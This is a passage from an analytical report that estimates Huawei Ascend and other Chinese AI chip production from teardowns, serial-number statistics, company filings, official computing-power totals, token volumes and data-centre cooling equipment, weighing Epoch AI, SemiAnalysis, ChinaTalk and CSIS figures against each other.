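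For months before the Kirin 9030 came out, observers disagreed about whether SMIC would make it on a 5 nm process, a 6 nm process or an improved N+2. In December 2025, TechInsights identified the process as N+3 and found it much less dense than commercial 5 nm processes (*SMIC N+3 Confirmed*, 2025).

The result matters for AI chips because the Ascend 950 reportedly uses N+3 too, although no teardown of a 950 seems to be public. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (March 2026) argued that N+3 would not be viable for data-centre chips because yields on such large dies would be too low. This seems to conflict with Epoch AI's estimate that Huawei will make more than a million 950s in 2026. TechInsights may have had larger dies in mind than the 950's 400 mm², or Huawei may be accepting poor yields. If neither is true, the estimate is too high.

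The Kirin 9050 Pro, a newer phone chip, has two stacked dies, and the lower one holds mostly cache memory and input/output circuits (Downing, 2026, *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says*). The earlier check on Huawei's wafer needs assumed one die per phone. If SMIC makes both dies on its advanced lines, each phone uses more of the wafers that could otherwise carry AI chips.

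### How TSMC came to make Ascend dies

In 2024 TechInsights bought an Atlas 300T A2, a Huawei accelerator card, ground down its processor and found that TSMC had made the die, according to Heise's *Surprise*. TSMC made the original Ascend 910 but says it has supplied nothing to Huawei since mid-September 2020. SMIC had therefore seemed the obvious manufacturer of the 910B, which appeared in servers as early as 2022.

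Bloomberg's *Huawei Technologies’ Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024) made the finding public on 22 October 2024. TSMC had already told the US authorities by then, according to Bicheno's *TSMC panics after being identified as the maker of new Huawei chip* (2024). Huawei replied that it had not produced any chips via TSMC since the 2020 restrictions and had "never launched the 910B chip". It had never held a launch event for the 910B, but Baidu alone had ordered more than 1,000 of them in 2023.

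The die matched chips that TSMC was making for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. This made the innocent explanation less likely, that Huawei was using up stock from before the ban, as it had with the laptop chip. TrendForce's *Huawei’s Proxy Tactics for Advanced Chips Expose New U.S. Sanctions Loophole* (2024) cites a Reuters report that Huawei had used Sophgo as a proxy. Sophgo denied any connection with Huawei. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, which the US government later sanctioned.

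John Moolenaar, chair of the House Select Committee on the CCP, called the affair a "catastrophic failure" of export controls and asked TSMC and the Commerce Department how large it was (TrendForce's *TSMC-Made Huawei Chips Raise U.S. Concerns* (2024)). The teardown could not show how many of the dies TSMC had made. Government officials later told CSIS that the number was more than two million, and Patel and colleagues put it at more than 2.9 million. Epoch AI values the wafers Huawei bought through Sophgo at roughly $500 million, or about $170 per die if there were 2.9 million dies.

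An order for 2.9 million dies would have been large for SMIC. CSIS's sources said that SMIC was processing 20,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and that only about 16 of the 80 Ascend dies on each wafer worked fully. At that rate, SMIC's whole 7 nm line would have needed nine months to make that many, or four months at Grunewald's higher yield.

TSMC is a listed company with audited accounts, but it sold the dies to Sophgo. An analyst who relied on sales records would have assigned them to the wrong designer. Connecting them with Huawei required a physical examination.

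In January 2025 the United States introduced the Foundry Rule, which lets chipmakers such as TSMC make advanced chips only for approved designers. CSIS thinks the rule will probably block shell companies, but warns that an approved designer could still be tempted to pass chips on to Huawei. Patel and colleagues believe that, besides AI chips, Huawei has used TSMC to make its data-centre processors and, through shell companies, the switches in its CloudMatrix systems.

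### The same dies in the 910C

In August 2025 TechInsights (2025) announced that it had obtained a 910C, Huawei's best "domestic" AI chip, and had finished its first analyses. Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reported the results on 3 October. TechInsights had examined several samples and concluded that TSMC made the logic dies. One sample had memory from Samsung and another had memory from SK Hynix, so both the logic and the memory in these samples were foreign.

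According to Bloomberg, TSMC said that the dies appeared to be the same kind that TechInsights had analysed in October 2024, and that it had since stopped making them. If so, Huawei was using dies from its stockpile and had not found a new way to get dies from TSMC.

A handful of chips is weak evidence about the rest. If TSMC made the dies for a share q of all 910Cs, the chance that n chips picked at random all contain TSMC dies is qⁿ. The table gives the lowest q for which this chance is at least one in 20.

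| Chips examined, all with TSMC dies | Lowest plausible TSMC share |
|---|---|
| 2 | 22% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 30 | 90% |

If TechInsights examined only two or three 910Cs, SMIC could still have made the dies for most of the others. The samples were probably not random either, since chips from one dealer may all come from the same batch.

Getting more samples may be harder now. China put TechInsights on its "unreliable entity" list in October 2025, according to Particle.news' *TechInsights Ties Huawei’s Kirin 9030 to SMIC’s N+3 Process*. TechInsights still examined the Kirin 9030 two months later, but that chip came in a phone on general sale.

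### Whether TSMC's dies were enough for every Ascend

The published figures allow a stronger test than the samples do. The following calculation starts from Patel and colleagues' shipment estimates for 2024 and 2025. It counts every chip from 2024 as a 910B, although only most of them were, and counts every chip from 2025 that was not a 910C as a 910B too.

| Chips shipped | Number | Dies needed |
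|---|---|---|
| 2024, 910B | 507,000 | 507,000 |
| 2025, 910B | 152,000 | 152,000 |
| 2025, 910C | 653,000 | 1,306,000 |
| Total | 1,312,000 | 1,965,000 |
| Total ÷ 80% packaging yield | | 2,456,000 |

TSMC's 2.9 million dies could have supplied all of these chips, with about 440,000 left over. Even if almost half of the chips from 2024 were 910Cs, Huawei would have needed only about 2.8 million dies. The conclusion is less secure with CSIS's figure of two million dies, which would cover the shipments only if hardly any packages failed. CSIS's sources said that a quarter of 910Cs did.

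The calculation shows that Huawei didn't need SMIC's dies, but Huawei may still have used some. Patel and colleagues say that the shipped chips contained dies from both manufacturers. But in September 2025 they expected the TSMC stockpile to run out within nine months. If SMIC had supplied half of the dies for the 2025 chips, about 1.35 million TSMC dies would have been left at the end of that year, enough to last through September 2026 at the 2025 rate even if SMIC supplied none in 2026. If the stockpile instead ran out by June 2026, that would mean most shipped Ascends had TSMC dies.

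An analyst who inferred SMIC's capacity from the number of Ascends in use, and assumed that all 1.3 million were Chinese-made, could credit SMIC with up to 2.5 million dies that came from Taiwan.

### How many dies SMIC made

In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations suggests that SMIC may have made "few or none" of Huawei's chips before the 950. McGuire points out that the 950, Huawei's flagship for 2026, has a lower rated speed than the 910C, and a company that could make the 910C in China would have little reason to follow it with a slower chip. Patel and colleagues had taken nearly the opposite view three months earlier. They forecast that SMIC would make about 2.5 million dies in 2025 and that many would go into storage for lack of memory.

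The 950's lower speed is weak evidence for McGuire's view. The 950 has about 65% of the 910C's speed, but its two dies have only 60% of the 910C's silicon area, so the smaller dies explain the drop. Huawei had a good reason to shrink the dies even if SMIC could make the larger ones, since a wafer of 950s provides more total computing power than a wafer of 910Cs.

McGuire also cites SemiAnalysis as estimating that only 200,000 to 300,000 Ascends were finished in 2025. But Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis give 805,000 for that year, and their figure of 250,000 to 300,000 is the number of 910Cs that CXMT's memory could support in 2026. Anyone using the lower number for 2025 would greatly overestimate how long TSMC's dies lasted.

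The forecast of 2.5 million SMIC dies is also questionable, because it depends on the disputed yield. CSIS's sources insisted that SMIC's yield was still 20% when the Financial Times reported 40%, and CSIS suggests that the newspaper's sources may have counted working chips with reduced performance. At a 20% yield, SMIC would have needed 13,000 wafers a month to make 2.5 million dies. That is about two thirds of the 7 nm output that CSIS reported for early 2025, but Patel and colleagues wrote that Ascend received a relatively low share. At Grunewald's yield of 46.7%, SMIC would have needed only about 5,600 wafers a month.

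Both views fit the chips that TechInsights opened, because any SMIC dies in storage would not have been in products it could buy. If SMIC made the forecast 2.5 million dies, Huawei had those plus 2.9 million from TSMC. The shipped chips needed 2.5 million, so about 2.9 million were left at the end of 2025, most of them from SMIC. If McGuire is right, fewer than half a million were left.

Production in 2026 should make it possible to tell the two apart. Epoch AI expects 430,000 more 910Cs that year, which need almost 1.1 million dies after packaging losses. If the TSMC stockpile supplied all the earlier chips, at most about 440,000 of its dies would be left, so SMIC would have to provide the other 600,000 or more. Opening a few 910Cs with late date codes would therefore be worthwhile. If they all had TSMC dies, either Huawei made fewer 910Cs than Epoch thinks or the stockpile was larger than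 2.9 million dies.

With enough samples, analysts could use the size of the stockpile to help estimate total production. Suppose Huawei has used all 2.9 million TSMC dies, and 60 of 100 dies from randomly chosen Ascends came from TSMC. Huawei would then have used about 2.9 ÷ 0.6 = 4.8 million dies in total, with a 95% range of roughly 4.1 to 5.8 million.

### Estimating production from serial numbers

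Serial numbers can turn a small sample into a count without any knowledge of factories. Statisticians call this the German tank problem, after the Allies' use of the method in the Second World War. If a manufacturer numbers its products 1, 2, 3 and so on, and an analyst sees a random sample of k products, the standard estimate of the total is:

N ≈ m + m/k − 1

Here m is the highest serial number in the sample. The total is at least m and probably somewhat larger. The gaps between the sampled numbers average m/k − 1, so the formula assumes a gap of the same size above m.

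Suppose an analyst finds the numbers 23, 61, 88, 140 and 172. The estimated total is 172 + 172/5 − 1, or about 205. The true total is between 172 and 313 with 95% confidence. The upper limit is 172 divided by the fifth root of 0.05, because with a larger total there would be less than a 5% chance that all five numbers were 172 or lower.

The Allies collected numbers from the gearboxes, engines, chassis and other parts of captured tanks. Two economists who worked on the project, Richard Ruggles and Henry Brodie, published the results in 1947 alongside German production records found after the war. The table compares monthly tank production with the estimates.

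| Month | Serial-number estimate | Conventional intelligence | German records |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1940 | 169 | 1,000 | 122 |
| June 1941 | 244 | 1,550 | 271 |
| August 1942 | 327 | 1,550 | 342 |

Conventional intelligence estimates were four to eight times the true figures. The serial-number estimate was almost 40% too high in the first month but within 10% in the other two.

Even a modest sample of serial numbers could improve on current estimates of Ascend chip production, such as those by Epoch AI and Grunewald, which are based on memory chip and wafer supplies. If the serial numbers run in an unbroken sequence, thirty random ones would put the upper limit on the total only about 10% above the highest number seen. Collecting them would not require destroying any chips, since card and server labels often show the numbers and operators can usually read them with management software.

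The difficulty is that the formula works only if Huawei numbers its chips in sequence. Many manufacturers build a factory, model or date code into the serial number, and an analyst has to separate these from the part that counts units. If the count starts at an unknown number, the analyst can use the distance between the highest and lowest numbers:

N ≈ (highest − lowest) × (k + 1)/(k − 1) − 1

For the five numbers above, this gives about 223. The total from either formula is too high if Huawei skips blocks of numbers, and too low if it restarts the sequence every year without marking the year. Numbers on cards or servers can be used to estimate how many of those products were made, but not how many dies are inside them.

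Date codes are less useful because thousands of chips can carry the same week's code. A large random sample would show how production changed over time, but not how many chips were made. If twice as many sampled chips dated from the second half of 2025 as from the first, output probably doubled, and a reliable total for either half could be used to estimate the other.

Both methods are also easy to defeat once the manufacturer knows about them. Germany did not know that its gearbox numbers could be used to estimate its production. Huawei could assign random serial numbers to its chips at almost no cost and keep a private list linking them to production records.

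## Evidence from Chinese company filings and official statistics

Huawei has no public shareholders, so it can keep its production records private. Several of its Chinese rivals are publicly traded and must publish accounts, and government agencies publish totals for the whole country's computing power. These records help check estimates of the number of Ascend chips, though they don't give the number itself.

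### Cambricon's unit counts

Cambricon, a Beijing chip designer that competes with Huawei for SMIC's wafers, went public in Shanghai in 2020. In its annual report for 2025, it reported making 127,673 units and selling 117,436, and gave the growth in both since 2024. Epoch AI uses these figures to estimate sales of the Siyuan 590, the AI chip that brings in nearly all of Cambricon's revenue. The unit counts also include edge chips, which are cheap processors used outside data centres, so Epoch has to subtract them.

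| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Units made in 2024 | 127,673 ÷ 5.0984 | 25,040 |
| Units sold in 2024 | 117,436 ÷ 3.0157 | 38,940 |
| Edge chips sold in 2024 | 38,940 − 25,040 | 13,900 |
| Price of an edge chip | 6.54 million yuan ÷ 13,900 | 470 yuan |
| Edge chips sold in 2025 | 3.39 million yuan ÷ 470 | 7,200 |
| Siyuan 590s sold in 2025 | 117,436 − 7,200 | 110,200 |

The first two steps undo the reported growth of 409.84% in production and 201.57% in sales. The third step is the weakest, because Epoch assumes that Cambricon made only 590s in 2024 and sold them all that year. Outside estimates of 25,000 to 26,000 chips for 2024 support this.

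The result for 2025 hardly depends on that assumption. Revenue from edge chips fell by about half that year, so at a constant price the number sold also fell by about half. Even if every unit sold in 2024 had been an edge chip, which the revenue figures rule out, Cambricon would still have sold about 97,000 Siyuan 590s in 2025, compared with a maximum possible 117,436.

Epoch also checks the 2024 figure of 25,040 chips against purchases by Cambricon's largest customer, probably ByteDance, which provided 79.1% of revenue that year. According to press reports, ByteDance bought about 20,000 chips, which is 80% of 25,040. The match assumes that every customer paid the same price, but Epoch elsewhere suggests that ByteDance got a steep discount. A 20% discount would make little difference, since 79.1% of revenue would then correspond to about 83% of the chips and a total of about 24,000.

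Without the unit counts, an analyst would have had to divide revenue by price, as with Nvidia. Cambricon's revenue from data-centre products was 6.48 billion yuan in 2025, and reports in September of that year put the market price of a 590 at 60,000 to 80,000 yuan, which gives 81,000 to 108,000 chips. Dividing the same revenue by the unit counts gives an average price of about 58,800 yuan ($8,500), slightly below the reported range, perhaps because large customers got discounts.

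The conversion to computing power is now more uncertain than the number of chips. Epoch uses a published rate of 512 trillion 8-bit operations a second, or 0.26 H100e per chip. Another published specification gives 345 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which would be 0.35 H100e per chip if the rate doubles at 8 bits. Cambricon's 2025 sales come to 29,000 H100e at the first rate or 38,000 H100e at the second.

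The filing also provides a check on the memory estimates. A Siyuan 590 has 80 GB of HBM, the capacity of five 16 GB stacks. Cambricon made about 153,000 units in 2024 and 2025, which would have used fewer than a million stacks even if a fifth of the packages failed. Epoch assumes that Huawei got 80% of China's 13 million foreign stacks. That leaves 2.6 million for everyone else, which is more than enough for Cambricon.

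### What the other chip firms disclose

ChinaTalk's tally of Chinese designers totals about 904,000 H100e, with a range of 560,000 to 1.1 million. The newsletter attributes the width of the range mainly to the conversion factors, especially Huawei's. The lower end looks too low if Epoch AI is right about Huawei, because the low ends of Epoch's ranges for Huawei alone are 130,000 H100e for 2024 and 450,000 for 2025, a total of 580,000.

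Company accounts are less helpful for most other firms than for Cambricon. The consolidated accounts of Alibaba and Baidu leave out sales within each group, so chips Alibaba buys from T-Head, or Baidu from Kunlunxin, don't appear as revenue. Hygon is listed separately, but it sells ordinary server processors as well as AI chips, so an analyst first has to separate out the AI chip revenue.

Even for Cambricon, ChinaTalk's figure of 170,000 chips is about 35,000 higher than Epoch's total for 2024 and 2025. Older chip models may account for the difference, but ChinaTalk treats all 170,000 as if they were as fast as the Siyuan 590.

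ChinaTalk's counts for three of the smaller firms, Iluvatar (53,000 chips), Moore Threads (25,000) and Enflame (80,000), stop around June 2025. MetaX has sold about 25,000. The tally leaves out Tsingmicro and Sunrise, which have each shipped at least 10,000 chips, because their specifications are not public. ChinaTalk expects prospectuses from firms preparing to sell shares to give better figures for revenue and shipments. Better figures would not change the total much, since doubling the three mid-2025 counts would add only 28,000 H100 equivalents, or 3%.

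SMIC's and Huawei's filings would matter most, but neither company reports AI chips separately. As ChinaTalk's *China's Weird Chip Surplus, Explained* points out, ByteDance isn't listed, so one of the largest buyers of AI chips does not publish its capital spending.

### Shipment counts and public tenders

Market research firms estimate shipments for the whole industry, including Huawei. The American firm IDC counted more than 2.7 million AI accelerator cards shipped in China in 2024, of which more than 820,000 were Chinese, according to *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告（2025年）* (2025), a report by the state telecommunications research academy CAICT (中国信通院).

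Other counts for 2024 are much lower. The Chinese magazine Caijing estimated that China added 300,000 Huawei chips that year. It also cited a SemiAnalysis estimate of 550,000 domestic chips, but most Chinese industry insiders it spoke to did not find that figure credible.

IDC probably counts more kinds of card. Its figures imply nearly 1.9 million foreign cards for 2024, but analysts cited by Epoch AI estimate that Nvidia shipped only about a million H20s, its main AI chip for China at the time. ChinaTalk's median estimate for smuggled chips that year adds 140,000. Most of the remaining 700,000 or so were probably weaker cards, and the Chinese total may include many weak cards too. Without a breakdown by chip model, an analyst can't convert IDC's count to H100e. Epoch notes that firms like IDC don't publish the estimation models they use.

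Public tenders are more specific because state-owned buyers name the equipment they want. China Mobile, a state-owned telecom operator, sought a total of more than 9,200 Ascend servers in two tenders. A server usually has four to eight chips, so the total comes to between 37,000 and 74,000 chips, or 12% to 25% of the Huawei chips that Caijing counted for 2024. The tenders don't show when the winning dealers delivered the servers.

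Tenders also exclude purchases by private buyers such as ByteDance and Alibaba. Caijing found at least 30 tenders for city computing centres up to mid-October 2024, worth at least 27.5 billion yuan, but ChinaTalk describes the local government data as messy and incomplete. Adding up tenders therefore gives a partial count of state orders.

Figures from the three state telecom operators put an upper limit on the number of Ascends they have in shared use. At the end of 2025 they had just over 94.4 exaflops of AI computing power that they could allocate to users, measured at 16-bit precision, according to the industry newspaper 中国电子报. An exaflop is a million trillion operations a second. Supplying all of that capacity would take about 295,000 910Bs, at 320 trillion operations a second each, or about 118,000 of the faster 910Cs. Some of the capacity comes from Nvidia chips, so the actual number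 of Ascends is lower.

### The official total for the whole country

China's government also publishes the combined speed of all the AI computing equipment in the country. A reader of ChinaTalk's tally linked to a speech on the National Data Administration's website that put the total at 1,590 exaflops at the end of 2025. The link dates from 23 March 2026, and Trivium China's *Liu Liehong talks up China’s AI surge* (2026) reports that the agency's head, Liu Liehong, spoke at the China Development Forum that day. CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) reports the same total from the agency's annual report.

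To convert this total to H100 equivalents (H100e), an analyst needs to know which number format it refers to, because the same chip runs faster in formats that use fewer bits. The table divides the total by the H100's speed in each format.

| Number format | H100's speed (trillion operations a second) | China's total in H100e |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 1,979 | 800,000 |
| 16-bit | 990 | 1.6 million |
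| 32-bit, using the H100's matrix units | 495 | 3.2 million |
| 32-bit, without them | 67 | 24 million |

The last row is impossible, since Epoch AI estimates that the leading designers have sold only about 20 million H100e worldwide. Official announcements often omit the number format, but the ones before and after the end-of-2025 total specify 16 bits. CAICT's report gives 788 exaflops for June 2025, and CGTN (2026) gives 1,880 for March 2026. The end-of-2025 total falls between them, so 1.6 million H100e is almost certainly the right conversion.

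Earlier totals used a different number format, so they are not directly comparable with the 788 exaflops of June 2025. According to the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025), the industry ministry put AI computing at 90 exaflops at the end of 2024, out of 280 for all computing. The data agency's report for that year, *数字中国发展报告（2024年）* (国家数据局, 2025), specifies that the 280 is in 32-bit operations. IDC's estimate of 725 exaflops for 2024, reported by 谷, suggests that China's AI computing power grew by less than a tenth in the next six months, if IDC also used 16-bit numbers. Comparing the 788 with the ministry's 90 would instead show almost ninefold growth.

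### Comparing the official total with chip estimates

The official total of 1.6 million H100e doesn't separate Chinese chips from foreign ones, so an analyst has to subtract the imports. ChinaTalk estimates that China has about 460,000 H100e of legally imported chips and 452,000 of smuggled ones. Subtracting both leaves about 700,000 H100e of Chinese chips. If operators left smuggled chips out of their reports, the remainder is 1.15 million. ChinaTalk's own estimate of 904,000 for Chinese chips is roughly in the middle, so the official total supports that estimate but doesn't narrow its range.

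Changes in the total are more informative. *绿色算力发展研究报告：2026年我国日均词元调用量约140万亿* (文, 2026) reports CAICT's figure for June 2026. *大咖说丨刘文强：中国算力发展的十大趋势* (王, 刘 and 张, 2026) gives 2,592 exaflops for September 2026, up 146% in a year, which implies about 1,054 exaflops for September 2025.

| End of | Exaflops | H100e | Added since the previous row (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 788 | 800,000 | |
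| September 2025 | 1,054 | 1.07 million | 270,000 |
| December 2025 | 1,590 | 1.61 million | 540,000 |
| March 2026 | 1,880 | 1.90 million | 290,000 |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | 2.21 million | 310,000 |
| September 2026 | 2,592 | 2.62 million | 410,000 |

Some of the increase in the last quarter of 2025 probably came from counting more of the equipment that already existed. The increase is about as large as Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's production for the whole year, 530,000 H100e, and roughly twice the increase in the quarters before and after.

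The way the government collects data makes this plausible. In January 2025, Shanghai's industry commission (上海市经济信息化委, 2025) asked every computing centre with more than 100 standard racks to register its own figures on a national platform within a week, as part of a yearly survey for the industry ministry. A standard rack is 2.5 kW, so the 250 kW threshold should include any cluster with more than a few hundred AI chips. If operators update their entries mainly for the survey, equipment installed earlier in the year could first appear in the December total.

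The government can directly monitor only some of this equipment. At the end of 2025, the data agency's platform could monitor 857,000 petaflops, according to *我国建成高质量数据集超10万个,规模超890PB* (高, 2025). That was 54% of the national total. The share had risen to about 72% by March 2026, according to CGTN. Monitoring a data centre's capacity also does not show who made its chips.

The increase in 2026 is still a useful check on production estimates. China added about one million H100e in the first nine months. Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei in 2026, 880,000 H100e, comes to 660,000 over nine months if production is steady. The remaining amount, about 350,000, seems reasonable for imports and all other Chinese designers.

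The estimates based on wafers don't fit nearly as well. Grunewald's ten million dies would be enough for five million 910Cs, or 3.9 million H100e a year. Nine months of that output would be nearly three times the official increase from all sources. Unless the government leaves out many data centres, most of those dies either do not exist or have not reached a working computer. This independently supports the view that memory, or a wafer supply much smaller than Grunewald assumes, is limiting Huawei's output.

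### Reasons to exaggerate or understate

China's national government has little need to inflate its total for AI computing power at the moment, because reported growth is far above what its target requires. The current five-year plan for the information and communications industry, *信息通信行业发展“十五五”规划* (2026), aims to raise AI computing power from 1,590 exaflops in 2025 to 9,800 in 2030, which requires growth of 44% a year.

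Local governments may have a stronger motive, since they compete for investment and prestige. Guizhou reported more than 150 exaflops in 2025, nearly three times as much as the year before, according to China Daily (2026). Jiangsu's provincial government claims 65.5 exaflops of AI computing in *Jiangsu's Computing Power Ranks at the Forefront Nationwide* (2026), and Beijing's municipal government claims 60 in *Beijing Strives to Grow AI Industry Scale to over 550 Billion Yuan* (2026). These three make up about a sixth of the national total. Adding up the figures for all provinces would be a good test of the national figure, but local announcements often omit the number format, and a province that switched from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers would seem to have grown several times over.

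The government's count of large clusters, which reached 52 in September 2026, may be too high even if its total for computing power is right. An Alibaba Cloud researcher quoted by ChinaTalk describes "fake" 10,000-chip clusters, whose owners have that many chips but keep them in several data centres. Idle chips also count in full, since the statistics measure capacity rather than use.

Those who report figures also have reasons to understate them. Operators may not want to register smuggled Nvidia chips, and a high figure for domestic production could lead the United States to tighten its controls on equipment and memory. That risk gives Huawei a reason to understate its output, but it also has a reason to overstate it, because customers are more likely to adopt its chips if they believe it can supply them in volume. Listed firms such as Cambricon have less freedom to misstate their figures,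 since auditors check their accounts and investors can sue over false ones. Cambricon's count is therefore more trustworthy than Huawei's statements at product launches.

### If the disclosures stopped

All these records depend on the Chinese government's permission. It could exempt chip firms from publishing unit counts, take them off the stock market or stop announcing national totals. Outsiders would notice and could treat the change as a warning, but it would not show how much production had grown.

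Without unit counts, analysts could still estimate production from revenue and market prices with limited loss of accuracy. For Cambricon in 2025, this method would have given an estimate at most about 27% below Epoch's. Without revenue figures as well, analysts would have to extrapolate from old data. Cambricon's production rose fivefold in 2025, to 127,673 units. An analyst who had only the 2024 figure and assumed that output would double would have expected 50,000.

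The government could also keep publishing but make the numbers less useful, for example by no longer stating the number format or by combining AI computing and ordinary servers in one figure. Older totals would soon be a poor substitute, because the 788 exaflops reported for June 2025 were less than a third of the total 15 months later.

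## Evidence from computing demand and data centres

Official totals of computing power depend on what operators report. Analysts can check them against the work done by AI chips in China and the data centres that house the chips. Both kinds of evidence, like the official totals, cover Ascend and Nvidia chips together.

### From workloads to chips

In April 2026, ChinaTalk estimated China's stock of AI chips from the country's workloads. Its analyst listed the AI services that Chinese companies and agencies run, estimated how many chips each service uses, and then allowed for idle chips.

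Business customers need the most computing power. For them, ChinaTalk started with American data from OpenAI, which has disclosed that about 200 organisations each use more than a trillion tokens a year and that roughly 9,000 use more than 10 billion. A token is a word or part of a word, the unit in which language models read and write text. At these minimum values, the customers use:

200 × 1 trillion + 9,000 × 10 billion = 290 trillion tokens a year

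ChinaTalk assumes that one H100e processes 0.8 million tokens an hour, so this work would keep about 41,000 H100e busy all year. It then adds a guess for OpenAI's competitors and assumes that Chinese businesses use 40% as much as American ones, which gives 50,000 H100e for China. That implies 125,000 for the United States, so only a third of the American figure comes from disclosed data.

Estimates for other categories rest on even less data. ChinaTalk allots 30,000 H100e to recommendation algorithms, such as those that choose videos on Douyin, and 45,000, the figure it trusts least, to surveillance, military and industrial uses. In total, it estimates that inference, the running of finished models, uses 237,000 H100e continuously.

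Training comes in bursts, so ChinaTalk estimates chip-hours per year instead. It starts with the 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek disclosed for training its V3 model and adds 50% for likely underreporting. Scaling this up to cover five large developers, ten mid-sized ones, and state and military users gives 298 million chip-hours a year. A chip that trains models for four months a year, at 80% use, provides 2,336 chip-hours.

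| Step | Calculation | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Chips busy with inference | | 237,000 |
| Chips deployed for inference | ÷ 55% | 431,000 |
| Training pool | 298 million ÷ 2,336 | 128,000 |
| Minimum stock | 431,000 + 128,000 | 558,000 |
| Total stock | ÷ 20% | 2.8 million |

The 55% figure allows for low demand at night and spare capacity for busy periods. The 20% figure is meant to be the share of all the chips China has ever bought that are in use at a given moment. It allows for chips in transit, clusters still starting up, and reserves.

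This last step has by far the largest effect on the answer. ChinaTalk considers anything from 10% to 30% plausible, which gives a total of 5.6 million H100e at 10% and 1.9 million at 30%. This range does not account for any error in the 237,000 figure.

### Idle time counted twice

The 298 million training hours are equivalent to 34,000 H100e running all year. ChinaTalk's pool of 128,000 already allows for the eight months in which training chips sit idle. Dividing the pool by 20% allows for those months again and gives a stock of 640,000, of which only about 5% is in use. Without this second adjustment, the total falls from 2.8 million to 2.3 million.

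The inference figure has a similar problem. If 20% is the share of all chips that are busy, it should be applied to the busy chips, not to the 431,000 deployed ones. The total would then be:

(237,000 + 34,000) ÷ 20% ≈ 1.4 million H100e

ChinaTalk's calculation works for inference if 20% is instead the share of chips that operators have deployed at all, but that share seems far too low. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, assume that a chip goes into service four months after its sale. China's official AI computing power grew by 146% in the year to September 2026. At that growth rate, a four-month lag would leave about 26% of all chips waiting to be deployed, compared with the 80% implied by a 20% share.

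If the other 74% were busy 55% of the time, about 41% of all chips would be in use at any given time. The workloads ChinaTalk counts would then need only 660,000 H100e, less than its tally of domestic chips. ChinaTalk has therefore probably missed a lot of demand, which its low estimate of fleet use happens to offset.

The industry ministry put the utilisation of the country's computing facilities much higher, at 71.4% in June 2026, according to Xinhua's *1일 평균 사용량 140조 개 이상...中 토큰 경제, 新 성장 동력으로 부상* (2026). The article doesn't define utilisation, and the ministry may be counting capacity that customers have rented, even when the chips are idle. If ChinaTalk had used 71.4% in its last step, its total would have been 780,000.

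### Why the two totals match

ChinaTalk's count by source also came to 2.8 million H100e. It included the 904,000 from Chinese designers, about 912,000 from legal and smuggled imports, and about 1,026,000 that Chinese companies rent abroad. Different analysts produced the two totals and compared them only after finishing, so they did not adjust either total to match the other.

The close match is still mostly luck. The count by source has a 90% range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million, about as wide as the range for demand. Two unbiased estimates with errors that large would agree to within 5% only about one time in ten.

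The rented chips also fit poorly with the demand calculation. A company that rents chips has no reason to pay for ones that are still in transit, so it should use far more than 20% of them. At the 55% rate ChinaTalk uses for deployed chips, the rented chips alone would do the work of 564,000 H100e, about twice the 271,000 that ChinaTalk found for all of China's inference and training. Either Chinese companies rent far fewer chips than ChinaTalk estimates, or they use AI much more than it estimates. The estimate of rented chips is very uncertain, ranging from 600,000 to 1.8 million, and depends heavily on one ByteDance cluster in Malaysia.

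To count Chinese-made chips, an analyst would have to subtract the imported and rented chips from the demand total. This leaves about 850,000 H100e, close to ChinaTalk's tally, but the remainder is slightly below zero if fleet use is 30% and 3.6 million if it is 10%. If Huawei had made twice as many chips as Epoch AI estimates, the count by source would rise to 3.5 million, still well within the range for demand. The match is therefore some evidence that the total is in the low millions, but it can't confirm any estimate of Ascend production.

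### Token volumes

Official token counts seem to imply a far larger stock. In March 2026 the National Data Administration disclosed that China processes 140 trillion tokens a day, according to Fortune (2026). A reader of ChinaTalk pointed out what this would mean at the newsletter's assumed speed:

140 trillion ÷ 24 hours ÷ 0.8 million ≈ 7.3 million H100e

That is about 30 times the 237,000 in ChinaTalk's estimate, before allowing for idle chips. By June the official volume had passed 500 trillion tokens a day, according to TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026). The same calculation then gives 26 million H100e, more than the roughly 20 million that the leading designers had sold worldwide by early 2026.

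The mistake is probably that ChinaTalk assumed too low a processing speed. Even if all 2.21 million H100e in the official June total had done nothing but process these tokens, each would have had to handle 9.4 million an hour, about 12 times ChinaTalk's assumption. Such speeds are plausible for light use, because ChinaTalk also estimates that 300 million casual users, at 1,000 tokens a day each, need about 1,000 H100e, or 12.5 million tokens an hour per H100e.

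Tokens differ greatly in how much computing they need. A small model needs much less per token than a large one, and reading a token (prefill) usually takes less chip time than writing one (decode). AI agents repeatedly read the same documents and instructions, and a well-designed system can store and reuse much of that work. Software can also increase how much the same hardware handles. Yicai's *我国日均词元调用量已突破500万亿* (2026) describes a system called Mooncake that runs prefill and decode on separate groups of chips and handles 75% more requests on the same hardware.

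Between March and June, the official token volume rose about 3.6-fold, while official AI computing power rose by 16%. Estimating chips from tokens would have suggested that China's stock had more than tripled in three months. ChinaTalk's forecast for the end of 2026 has the same weakness. If inference grows fivefold and chip numbers grow with it, China would need about 11 million H100e, but the official total in September was 2.6 million.

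### From cooling equipment to chips

Satellite images reveal more about data centres than about fabs. AI chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, which most data centres release through large fans and towers on the roof or beside the building. Rows of backup generators and a nearby electrical substation also help distinguish a data centre from a warehouse, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, although Chinese substations are often indoors.

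Epoch converts the visible equipment into a number of chips in two steps:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

chips = IT power ÷ power per chip

IT power is the electricity available for the computing equipment alone. The cooling overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. Power per chip includes each chip's share of the server and network around it. For most non-Nvidia chips, Epoch puts this total at 1.74 times the power of the chip itself.

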